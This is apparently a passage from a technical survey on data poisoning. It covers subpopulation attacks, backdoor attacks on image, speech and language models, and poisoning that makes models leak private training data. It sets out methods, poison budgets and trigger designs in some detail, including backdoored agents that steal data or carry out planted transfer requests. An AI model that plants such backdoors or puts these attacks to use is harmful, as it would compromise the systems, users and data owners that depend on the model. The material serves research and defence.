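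Similar targets are easier to attack together. Koh and Liang used a single poisoned image to make a model misclassify 53% of 30 photographs of the same dog. Jagielski and colleagues later ran gradient matching on sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded on 7.2% of the targets when they were chosen at random from a class and on 13.4% when they came from one cluster of similar images.

### The subpopulation goal

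A subpopulation attacker wants errors on a whole group instead. Jagielski and colleagues describe the group with a filter function F, which gives 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others, and measure both kinds of damage as changes in the error rate:

> target damage = error rate after poisoning − error rate before, on inputs with F(x) = 1
>
> collateral damage = the same difference, on inputs with F(x) = 0

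The extremes are a targeted attack, where F selects a single input, and an availability attack, where F selects every input. The researchers test the attack on data that the attacker never had, so memorised errors on a few known examples don't count as success.

Any wrong answer counts as damage under this definition. *(A)iSpy* (2026), which studies attacks from inside compromised training software, uses a stricter definition in which the model must assign the group to one chosen class, for example by labelling green cars as birds.

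The attacker can choose the group in two ways. FeatureMatch uses annotations, such as a person's age bracket or the colour of a car, and suits an attacker who already has a group in mind. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a similar model on separate data from the same source and clusters examples by their features at one of the model's layers. The attacker can then pick a cluster that is both useful and easy to attack.

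Attacks do more damage when they target clusters in feature space rather than clusters of raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, average target damage in the five worst-hit groups was 18.7 percentage points with pixel clusters and 32.7 with clusters based on the last layer. A network's predictions for a group are easier to change if the network already represents the members as similar.

The simplest poisoning method is label flipping. The attacker takes examples of the group from the separate data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. This requires some control over labels, unlike a clean-label attack. Jagielski and colleagues set the number of poisoned examples relative to the group's size, for example one for each clean training example in the group.

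### How much damage the attack does

At this one-to-one budget, 126 mislabelled images, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error rate on one CIFAR-10 group by 74 percentage points. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model classified by gender, 29 mislabelled images raised one group's error rate by 50 points. The table gives results for label flipping with ClusterMatch. IMDB is a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative, and UCI Adult is a set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. VGG-16 is a pretrained image network, and BERT is a pretrained language model.

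| Dataset and model | Target damage, worst group (points) | Target damage, average of worst five (points) | Collateral damage, average of worst five (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 34.8 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers trained | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, last layer trained | 22.2 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16, all layers trained | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
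| IMDB, BERT, last layers trained | 4.9 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, BERT, all layers trained | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult, small network | 37.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

These groups had the most damage out of as many as 100, so they show what an attacker can do when free to choose the group. Some are also very small. A UTKFace group with 29 training images probably has only about 25 test images, so its error rate is imprecise.

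An attacker who wants to harm a particular demographic group can expect to do less damage than one who targets clusters of similar data. With two poisoned examples per clean one, the five worst-hit UTKFace groups lost an average of 33.5 points of accuracy when groups were defined by clustering and 19.2 when they were defined by age and race. Targeting a demographic group can widen the gap in accuracy between groups, which is sometimes the attacker's main goal.

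Collateral damage of one or two points can lower overall accuracy more than the much larger losses on the targeted groups, because it applies to almost all the data. Each of the five CIFAR-10 groups in the second row made up about 0.7% of the training images. A loss of 61.6 points on so small a group lowers overall accuracy by less than half a point, while a loss of 1.3 points on everything else lowers it by almost 1.3. A developer who noticed a drop in overall accuracy would therefore mostly be seeing the collateral damage. Some of that damage may be ordinary variation between training runs, which could also explain why one of the IMDB figures is negative.

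Knowing the victim's type of network helps the attacker a lot. When Jagielski and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 with features from a ResNet-50 and attacked the fully trained VGG-16, average target damage in the five worst groups was about 16 points instead of 62.

The attacker can also optimise the pixels of the mislabelled images. On ten UTKFace groups, with only the last layer trained and a one-to-one budget, plain label flipping caused 8.4 points of damage, and optimising the pixels with influence functions caused 38.6. This optimisation took an average of 5.4 hours per attack. A shortcut that leaves H out of the formula took 40 seconds and caused 15.5 points of damage. When all layers were trainable, the shortcut did worse than plain label flipping, and influence functions were too slow to run.

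### An impossibility argument, and who escapes it

Jagielski and colleagues also argue that some learners cannot defend themselves against this attack. The argument has four premises:

1. The data consist of k groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each input belongs to.
2. The learner gives every input in a group the same label.
3. It chooses that label only from the training labels in that group. The researchers call such a learner "locally dependent".
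4. There are two possible labels, and the learner chooses the one that produces fewer errors on the training data, which is the majority label in the group.

With n training examples, the smallest of the k groups can have at most n/k of them, since otherwise the groups would add up to more than n. The attacker copies every example in that group, reverses the labels on the copies and adds the copies to the training set. Each example in the group now appears with both labels, and the learner cannot tell which is genuine. By the third premise, the rest of the data can't help. According to the theorem, the learner will therefore return its original classifier with a probability below one half.

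The attack in the proof only produces a tie, which a learner might break correctly. One more mislabelled example would break the tie in the attacker's favour.

The attack needs fewer poisoned examples when the groups differ in size. With 1,000 examples in five groups, n/k is 200. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the underlying distribution, 20 poisoned examples are enough with probability above 99%.

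Work by Vitaly Feldman suggests that real learners that fit the premises include k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an input by looking at the most similar training examples, and linear models with more parameters than training examples. Feldman conjectured that neural networks behave similarly.

A learner can resist a subpopulation attack if data from outside the targeted group affect its decisions about that group. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows this with points on a plane. Mislabelling one cluster hardly moved the boundary of a logistic regression model, because correctly labelled clusters nearby held it in place, but a neural network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster. Real networks seem to fall between these two cases. If a model strictly followed the majority label within each group, a group with two poisoned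 examples for each clean one should drop to 0% accuracy, but none of the groups in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments did.

A developer can also get around the theorem by using information from outside the training set, because the theorem covers only algorithms that work without human input. Carefully checked test examples from each group would reveal the attack, but the developer has to know which groups to check.

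Existing automatic defences gave mixed results. TRIM repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples with the highest loss. On UTKFace, it reduced the damage to one group from 48 points to none, but the damage to another group rose from 24 points to 26. If the model already fits the poisoned examples, the genuine examples have the highest loss, so TRIM discards those instead. Activation clustering found all the poison in one UTKFace attack but removed a quarter of the training set along with it, and damage to the target group fell only from 22 points to 19.

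### Why some groups are easier to attack

Under the theorem, the smallest group takes the least poison to attack, but group size was a poor predictor of the amount needed in experiments at the University of Virginia. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured an attack's difficulty as the number of poisoned examples needed to make a linear SVM misclassify at least half of a group, divided by the size of the clean training set.

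For each group they first built several target models, which are classifiers that already make the desired mistakes. They then added poisoned points one at a time, choosing the point on which the current model's loss most exceeded the target model's. For one group, the attack needed 87 points with a good target model and 647 with a bad one. A better attack might therefore need fewer points, so the measured difficulties are upper limits.

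The researchers attacked 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets and 2,736 groups in UCI Adult. They left out groups that the clean model already got mostly wrong. The difficulty of attacking a group correlated strongly with the loss difference, which is how much worse the best target model fitted the clean training data than the clean model did. If a model can get the group wrong and still fit almost everything else, the clean data do little to counteract the poison. Difficulty did not correlate strongly with the group's size or the clean model's accuracy on it.

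In the two-dimensional examples, a group at the edge of its class is easy to attack because the boundary can rotate to cut it off. A group in the middle is hard to attack because a straight boundary can't reach it without also misclassifying its neighbours. In one dataset with well-separated classes, the amount of poison needed ranged from about 5% to 36% of the training set. When the classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to attack, and the hardest one in a similar example needed only 3.5%.

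*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article from the same project, compares two groups in UCI Adult that the clean model classified perfectly. An attack on low earners who had never married took 1,490 poisoned points, while one on divorced low earners in craft and repair jobs took 281. One everyday property that might explain such gaps is the share of high earners among people who otherwise fit the group's description, since these people already pull the model towards the wrong label. This share explained the gaps between some selected groups, but groups with similar shares still varied widely in how hard they were to attack.

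The loss difference resembles a measure that Xu and colleagues used for single targets, the size of the smallest training step that would make a clean model mislabel the target. In both cases, an attack is easier when the model the attacker wants is close to the clean model.

### Model size

Linear SVMs are simple models, and it was unclear whether these findings would carry over to neural networks. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on networks of different sizes. They trained the networks on UCI Adult, on CivilComments to detect toxic comments, and on CelebA to predict gender from photographs of celebrities. They defined the groups by annotations and flipped the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones.

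The attacks generally did more damage to larger models. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples in the group, the largest models had 82% more target damage than the smallest on UCI Adult, 27% more on CivilComments and no more on CelebA. With twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the differences were 89%, 45% and 22%. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model can memorise a small group separately, which makes it more like the locally dependent learner in the theorem.

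Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. When the researchers poisoned the 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, accuracy on such comments fell by 2 points for the smallest language model and 82 points for a larger one. Accuracy on the largest groups fell about equally in all models. Accuracy on the smallest groups hardly fell, which is the opposite of what the theorem would predict. Perhaps the networks did not treat them as groups, so flipping the labels of some members had little effect on the others.

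Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups were easier to damage, whereas Rose and colleagues found no correlation with size, but the two studies measured different things. Rose and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of poison that would work. Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels of a fixed share of each group, so larger groups received more poison. At their two-to-one setting, a group of 314 gets about 209 flipped labels and a group of 5,541 gets about 3,694. The greater damage to larger groups therefore does not show that they take less poison to attack.

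The models were also small by current standards, with at most 45 million parameters for the image networks. Nobody seems to have repeated the group experiments on much larger models, and later work on other poisoning goals disagrees about the effect of size. *Winter Soldier* (2025) taught language models a secret response and found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters seemed more sensitive to the poison than one with 135 million. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted worked about equally well at every model size, although their larger models also trained on more clean text. Neither result establishes how size affects subpopulation attacks, because those also have to overcome genuine examples of the group.

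### How small and how large a group can be

An attack is targeted if it is aimed at specific inputs the attacker already has, however many there are, while a subpopulation attack must work on new inputs from a group. Suppose someone wants a face recognition system to misidentify one person. If the attacker has the exact photograph the system will check, the attack is targeted. If a camera at the door takes a new picture every time, the attacker needs errors on all future pictures of that person, which is a subpopulation attack on a group of one. Koh and Liang's attack on 30 dog photographs was targeted because they made the poison for those 30 and did not need it to work on any others.

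Published experiments do not always fit this distinction. Rose and colleagues define a group as a set of points in the clean dataset, and they concede that their attacks could technically count as targeted. They prefer the term "subpopulation" because their method does not aim at any specific member of the group.

A test set may also contain too few members of a very small group to measure the damage. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 clusters, some clusters had no test examples. Gupta and colleagues kept only CelebA groups with at least 100 training images and 10 test images.

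Attacks on larger groups are harder to hide. If the group makes up a share s of all inputs, overall accuracy falls by s times the target damage, plus (1 − s) times the collateral damage. A loss of 60 points on 1% of inputs lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 points. The largest CelebA group, slim young people with dark hair, darker skin and no beard, makes up 37% of the training set, and the same loss there would lower overall accuracy by 22 points. The two-to-one attack would require flipping about 40,000 labels in this group, equal to a quarter of the whole training set.

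An attacker with that budget could ruin the model for everyone, but might need it to keep working for the other 63%, for example to discredit it with one group of customers while others keep using it. This would still be a subpopulation attack, though one that is easy to notice. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes harmed only about half of all inputs, but it was an availability attack because the attacker had no reason to keep the filter working on the rest.

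## Backdoors: misbehaviour that waits for a trigger

A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a pair of glasses. The target distribution is Pert(𝒟), which consists of inputs from 𝒟 with the trigger added, and the distribution to protect is all of 𝒟. For example, a photograph of a stop sign belongs to 𝒟, and the same photograph with the sticker belongs to Pert(𝒟).

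Researchers therefore report two numbers. Let T(x) be input x with the trigger added, y its correct label and y_target the label the attacker wants. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define the first number as:

> attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

This is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model f puts in the target class. It excludes inputs that already belong there, since the attacker's label would be correct for them. The second number, clean accuracy, is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Neither means much alone, because a model that labels every picture a bird has a perfect attack success rate for "bird", and an unpoisoned model has good clean accuracy.

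Cinà and colleagues count backdoors as integrity violations because an attacker could, for example, get past a face recognition system by wearing glasses that trigger the backdoor, while the system still identifies everyone else correctly.

### BadNets

The best-known early backdoor comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They imagined a customer who pays another company to train a neural network and accepts it only if it is accurate enough on the customer's own test data. A malicious company has to pass that test, but also wants the network to make mistakes when a trigger is present. The attack has four steps:

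1. Copy some of the training images at random.
2. Add the trigger to the copies.
3. Give the copies the labels the attacker wants.
4. Train the network on the originals and the copies together.

A stop sign with a sticker now has a different label from one without, so the network must learn to recognise the sticker to fit both.

Gu and colleagues tested backdoors on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

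| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Average clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs (last column) fell by 12 percentage points when the bomb was the trigger. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop.

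The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

In another version, the attacker accepted any wrong label. The backdoored network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square. A network trained on clean data classified 82% of the same images correctly, compared with 90% without the square, so the sticker itself caused a small part of the drop. Testing a clean model on the same images helps separate the backdoor's effect from the trigger's.

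### Poisoning alone, with a few dozen images

The attacker in BadNets controls the whole training process, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings to make the attack work on handwritten digits. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a much less powerful attacker, who can add a few images to the training set but knows neither the network nor the rest of the data.

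The researchers attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They digitally added purple sunglasses to photographs of various people and labelled them all with the name of one target person. With 57 such images in the training data, the system identified about 90% of other people as the target when they had the sunglasses on. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

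Chen and colleagues also tested the attack with glasses other than the trigger pair, and its success rate was 0%. The system had learned to react to that one pair, so other people were unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident.

The 57 poisoned images made up less than 0.01% of the dataset but roughly a tenth of the images labelled with the target's name, since the average person in the dataset had about 470 images.

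An attacker can also use a faint trigger in training and a stronger one later. When Chen and colleagues blended a random pattern into 115 training images at 20% strength, the attack succeeded on 54% of test images with the pattern at the same strength and 97% with it at 50%. Real sunglasses were a less reliable trigger. After 40 poisoned images, photographs of two of the five volunteers wearing them fooled the system every time, but photographs of the other three still sometimes failed after 200.

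In Chen and colleagues' smallest attack, five poisoned images were enough to make the system misidentify one chosen face photograph in all ten trials. They call this a backdoor too, with the photograph as the key, but it is closer to a targeted attack because it only has to work on that photograph and slightly noisy copies of it.

### Why a clean-label backdoor needs more than a pattern

The poisoned images in both studies have wrong labels, which makes them easier to find. Turner and colleagues hid 100 such images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ranked all the images by their loss on a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, and a person checking those 300 would see that the labels were wrong.

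A backdoor attack hardly works if the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, such as real birds labelled "bird". Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the images in a class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can already recognise a bird by its shape and colours, so it can classify these images correctly without learning the trigger.

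The researchers therefore made the birds harder for a network to recognise before adding the pattern. One method slightly changes the pixels to raise the loss of a separately trained network, but people can still recognise the picture. With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate passed 50% for half the classes. The network trained on the poisoned set had a low loss on the poisoned images but a high loss on the same images without the pattern, which suggests that it relied on the pattern.

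In one experiment, poisoning every image in the target class made the network misclassify all clean images of that class, because it had learned to recognise the class only by the trigger pattern. Unlearnable examples exploit the same kind of shortcut, but a backdoor attacker wants to avoid this result because any ordinary test would reveal it.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes clean-label backdoors as more challenging and underexplored in language processing.

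### Trigger, payload and purpose

The trigger determines when a model misbehaves. The payload is what the model then does, and the purpose is why the attacker wants it to do that. People often use "backdoor" for all three together.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a language model trained to name the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito. In some training examples, the researchers put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and had the model agree with the user instead. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion is the payload. This backdoor was made for research, but somebody else might use the same one to spread false information.

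The same trigger can activate different payloads. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, modified speech models to react to one person's voice. In one experiment, the model replaced everything the person said with "I am hacked". In another, it reversed the meaning of sentences, for example by changing "didn't" to "did". In a third, it added a request to transfer $5,000, which an AI agent reading the transcript might carry out. An attacker could use these payloads to silence someone, misquote them or steal from them.

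The attacker's purpose also affects how often the backdoor has to work. Krčo and colleagues point out that one transfer may be enough for a thief, and that a lower success rate may even help the attack go unnoticed. Someone who wants to distort a politician's words gains a little from each altered sentence, so they would want the backdoor to work as often as possible.

Payloads can also be harmless. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model. During pretraining, its developers planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Data owners can also use backdoors as watermarks to show that someone trained on their data.

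We can therefore treat a backdoor as a condition on a goal. An attacker can take almost any goal for ordinary inputs and apply it only to inputs with the trigger. When the goal is general errors, the result is the traffic-sign network that gave any wrong label. An attacker who wants refusals can make a model decline requests only when the trigger is present.

### The case for a separate category

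Many researchers instead list backdoors as a goal alongside the others. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, divide attack goals into untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks. Cinà and colleagues use a similar division and give two reasons for treating backdoors separately. The attacker has to alter inputs after training as well as the training data, and only the attacker knows the trigger, so it is hard for a defender to check for a backdoor. Some defences, such as trying to reconstruct the trigger from the model, also apply only to backdoors.

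These are good reasons for someone choosing a defence, but they concern the attacker's methods and the defender's difficulties more than what the attacker wants. Someone who knows that a model has a backdoor can't tell from that alone whether the attacker hopes to enter a building or copy private files.

Face recognition provides a better argument for treating backdoors as a separate category. An intruder may want a way in that nobody else can use, like a secret password. The trigger is then part of the goal as well as a way to hide the attack, though we still can't tell from it what the intruder wants to do once inside.

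### When the trigger occurs naturally

All these definitions assume that ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger. This is nearly true when the trigger is a strange phrase, but many possible triggers are common. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched public image collections for photographs that already contained two objects, such as a motorcycle and a pair of jeans. They changed the labels on these photographs so that one object became the trigger. With a fifth of the training data poisoned, models gave the attacker's label to 68% of images with the trigger. Their clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. The researchers ruled out triggers such as hands and eyes because they appear in so many pictures that they would often set off the backdoor by accident.

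If some ordinary inputs already contain the trigger, the attacker can preserve the model's normal behaviour only on the part of 𝒟 without it, and the more common the trigger is, the harder the damage is to hide. If the trigger is a pair of jeans, for example, the attack resembles a subpopulation attack on pictures with jeans. The difference is whether the attacker can place the trigger. An attacker who plans to put on jeans before walking past a camera has a backdoor, while one who wants the model to fail on whoever happens to be wearing jeans is attacking a subpopulation, even though the poisoned data and the model could be identical in both cases. Jagielski and colleagues make the same distinction, and count a reflection or an added face as a backdoor trigger, however natural it looks, because the attacker has to put it in the image.

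Researchers who work on language models often use "backdoor" more broadly:

- **Writing style.** *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes explicit triggers, such as words, from implicit ones, such as a style or sentence structure. Attackers can imitate a style in their own prompts, but a style that many people use naturally also defines a group of victims.
- **Topic.** *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses attacks in which the trigger is the meaning of the input, for example any question about a certain politician. Users bring up the topic themselves, so this is a subpopulation attack by the test above.
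- **Ordinary words in combination.** In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the payload is data theft and the trigger is a set of one to five technical terms anywhere in a question. Either the attacker or an unsuspecting user could type them. Longer combinations cause fewer accidental activations.

The phrase "natural trigger" is ambiguous. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) uses it for uncommon words that look natural in a prompt. The attacker chooses these words and puts them there, so this is an ordinary backdoor.

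The victim can supply the trigger without knowing it, for example in a file path. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in command-line agents and compared two triggers: file paths containing the company name "anthropic" and a string of rare characters. With 32 tries per prompt, their largest model produced the payload at least once for 92.7% of prompts with such a path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, so the trigger may not explain the whole gap. The paths in the test were new to the model. An attacker would not need access to the victim's computer, because the company's own files could contain the name.

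The voice attack is another borderline case. Krčo and colleagues' attacker controls the fine-tuning process, and so has more power than someone who can only poison data, but cannot alter the recordings that the finished model receives. The target triggers the attack by speaking. When the target was the actor Judi Dench, the attack worked on 90.2% of new recordings of her with one speech model and 97.0% with another, and it mistakenly affected 1.7% and 0% of recordings of other people. By the placement test, this is a subpopulation attack on a group of one. Krčo and colleagues call it a backdoor, with some justification, because the speaker's identity has no bearing on the correct transcript and the model would usually transcribe the same sentence correctly in another voice.

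A date trigger is even harder to classify. Suppose a model starts giving wrong answers to every prompt that mentions a date later than its release. The attacker doesn't need to insert the trigger and can be confident that users will eventually supply it. As with other backdoors, a developer who tests the model before that date sees nothing wrong, but the damage could eventually reach as many users as an availability attack.

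Models can show trigger-like behaviour that no attacker planted. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", which an attacker could exploit in the same way as planted ones. Finding a pattern that reliably changes a model's answer therefore does not prove that anyone poisoned its training data.

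## Poisoning to make a model leak private data

A privacy attacker poisons training data to learn about the other records in it. The model's predictions can stay accurate while revealing more about those records than they otherwise would. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and lets outsiders query it. An attacker who added a few records to the training data might be able to tell from the model's answers whether a particular person was a patient.

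Models leak some private information about their training data even without poisoning, because they usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on. The target damage is therefore the extra information the attacker gains from the poison. Collateral damage is still any loss of accuracy elsewhere, which might reveal the attack.

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, describe the goal as a guessing game:

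1. The developer collects a clean training set D and secretly picks one item z from a set of possibilities U.
2. The attacker, who knows U but not z, supplies the poison D_p.
3. The developer trains a model on D, D_p and z together.
4. The attacker queries the model and guesses z.

Different choices of U give different attacks:

- In membership inference, U contains one known record and "nothing". The attacker wants to know whether the record was in the training set, which could reveal a diagnosis if the data came from a medical trial.
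- In attribute inference, U contains versions of a person's record that differ in one unknown detail, such as whether the person is married.
- In data extraction, U contains every value a secret could have, such as all possible credit card numbers.

Property inference means learning about the training set as a whole. For example, a company might want to know what share of a competitor's e-mails are negative in tone.

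### Why mislabelled copies expose a record

The attacker needs the target record's presence in the training set to make as much difference as possible to the model's confidence. Adding many correct copies of the record for the model to memorise would not achieve this, because the model would then be confident about the record whether or not the original was in the training set.

Tramèr and colleagues show this with k-nearest neighbours, where the k most similar training examples vote on an input's label. If k is 5, the attacker adds two correctly labelled copies of the target, two mislabelled copies and one mislabelled example that is almost identical to it. If the target is in the training set, it votes with the four copies and the correct label wins by three votes to two. If it is absent, the near-copy is the fifth neighbour and the wrong label wins. One query therefore reveals whether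 the target was in the training set, provided no other training example is as similar to it as the near-copy.

A single example rarely has such a clear effect on a neural network, but outliers have more influence than ordinary examples. An attacker can turn an ordinary record into an outlier by adding mislabelled copies of it. If the training set contains several copies of a ship photograph labelled "truck", the correctly labelled original becomes the exception, and training on it noticeably raises the network's confidence that the photograph shows a ship.

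For one ship photograph, that confidence was at least 99.98% whether or not the photograph was in the training set. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies to the set, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the set also contained the original, and at most 2.4% if it didn't. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the network had trained on the original photograph.

The attacker estimates what losses to expect by training shadow models, which imitate the victim's model, using the same poison. Only half of them have the target in their training data. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each half's losses on the target, then checks under which distribution the victim's loss is more likely. Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and attacked 250 images, using each network in turn as the victim and the others as shadow models.

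They measured the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), because an attacker who flags many non-members cannot be sure that any flagged example is a member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 7% of members without poison and 59% with eight mislabelled copies per target, about 0.03% of the training set. To identify half of the members, the attacker had to accept a false-positive rate of 24% without poison but only 0.05% with it.

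Attacking all 250 images at once took up to 4,000 mislabelled copies and lowered test accuracy from 92% to 88%. Attacking one image would presumably lower accuracy much less. The copies of a target also need to have the same wrong label. When each copy had a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than it did with no poison.

An attacker can also use poison instead of shadow models, which take a lot of compute to train. With 16 poisoned copies of each target, a single confidence threshold for all images identified 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poison, the same method did no better than guessing.

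For attribute inference, the attacker adds mislabelled copies of both versions of the record. On the UCI Adult census data, 16 copies raised the true-positive rate for inferring a person's gender from 1% to 30%, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poison, the attack did worse than guessing from the person's other details, so the attacker learned nothing useful about that individual from the model.

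### Extracting a secret number

Tramèr and colleagues also hid random six-digit numbers in the training text of small GPT-2 language models, each after a passage of 125 tokens. The attacker knows the passage and ranks all million possible numbers by how likely the model finds them. The researchers measured success by exposure:

> exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank of the true number)

Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed, and the maximum is about 20 bits.

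| Attack | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Rank the numbers by likelihood | 3.1 bits |
| Also compare with shadow models | 7.4 bits |
| Also add 64 poisoned copies of the passage | 9.2 bits |
| Also choose the passage before the secret | 11.4 bits |

Shadow models help because any language model assigns 123456 a higher probability than most other numbers. The poison repeats the known passage followed by a string of zeros, so it works like a mislabelled copy. The model learns to predict zeros, which makes the true number more of an exception. With the full attack, half of the secrets took fewer than 230 guesses, compared with 9,018 without poison. The attacker needed to know at least about eight tokens just before the secret.

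### Exposing a whole class

These attackers already have all or most of the record they are asking about. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who wants to expose the training examples of a whole class, such as airplanes, without knowing them in advance. The attacker collects other airplane pictures and adds them to the training data with random wrong labels. General features of airplanes then no longer predict the label, so the network has to learn details of individual pictures to fit them.

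In a clean-label version, the attacker uses Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision method to give correctly labelled pictures from other classes the features of an airplane.

The researchers added 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones from CIFAR-10 and measured the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a classifier built on VGG-16, the average AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.90 when the poisoned images had wrong labels and to 0.87 when they had clean labels, while test accuracy fell from 81.5% to about 78%.

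The attacker could still rarely be sure whether a particular picture was in the training set. Without poison, the attack identified 1.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Poison with wrong labels raised this to 4.6%, and poison with clean labels raised it to 2.7%. The clean-label poison had no effect on the AUC when the victim trained the pretrained layers too, instead of leaving them unchanged.

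### Learning a statistic about the training set

Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar believed their paper *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021) was the first to study poisoning as an attack on privacy. Their attacker wants to find out which of two possible values is the share of training examples with some property. In one of their examples, several companies train a spam filter together, and one company wants to know whether 5% or 10% of the others' e-mails are negative in tone.

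The attacker contributes negative e-mails labelled as spam. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 training e-mails are poison, and a fifth of the genuine negative e-mails are spam. If 5% of the 1,900 genuine e-mails are negative, there are 95 of them, 19 of which are spam. With the poison, 119 of 195 negative e-mails are labelled spam, or 61%. If 10% are negative, the figure is 138 of 290, or 48%. An accurate filter will therefore tend to label an ambiguous negative e-mail spam in the first case and legitimate in the second. In general, the share labelled spam is:

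> (p + t(1 − p)q) / (p + t(1 − p))

Here p is the poison's share of the training set, t is the share of genuine examples that have the property, and q is the share of those that are spam.

Real models behave less predictably, so the attacker queries the model on several hundred ambiguous examples and uses shadow models to interpret the answers. With about 10% of the training data poisoned, the attacker picked the right share more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The attack worked for the tone of e-mails, race and gender in census data, and a random yes-or-no feature the researchers added. An earlier attack without poison did barely better than guessing on the random feature, even though it had access to the model's parameters.

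This attack exploits a model's ability to generalise, whereas membership inference exploits memorisation. It worked better with larger training sets, and Chase and colleagues proved that it succeeds against nearly optimal classifiers if enough inputs are ambiguous. An attacker can also ask whether the training set contains any record with a certain property. *SNAP* (2022) treats this question as a special case of property inference and a generalisation of membership inference.

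### Tampering with the weights instead of the data

An attacker can also make a model leak private data without altering the private training set. In *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024), the attacker edits the weights of a pretrained model and publishes the model. The victim then fine-tunes it on clean private data.

The edited weights contain "data traps". In a simple network, a trap is a unit that outputs w·x + b when this is positive and zero otherwise, with w and b set so that very few inputs x activate it. When a private example x activates the trap, training changes w by c·x and b by c, for some number c, so dividing the first change by the second gives x. The change is large enough to switch the unit off, so later examples don't overwrite the stored one.

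Feng and Tramèr used more elaborate traps to recover recognisable photographs and nearly perfect sentences from fine-tuned image and language models. The attacker had to read the model's weights after fine-tuning, and the traps reduced the models' accuracy somewhat. Another design let an attacker with only query access determine with certainty whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data.

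A second paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who trains a pretrained model further on records of interest before publishing it. When a victim fine-tunes the model, the records in the victim's data are reinforced, and the model tends to forget the others. For personal details in a language model with 125 million parameters, the attacker's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 4.9% to 87.4%, and the loss on ordinary text after fine-tuning was unchanged.

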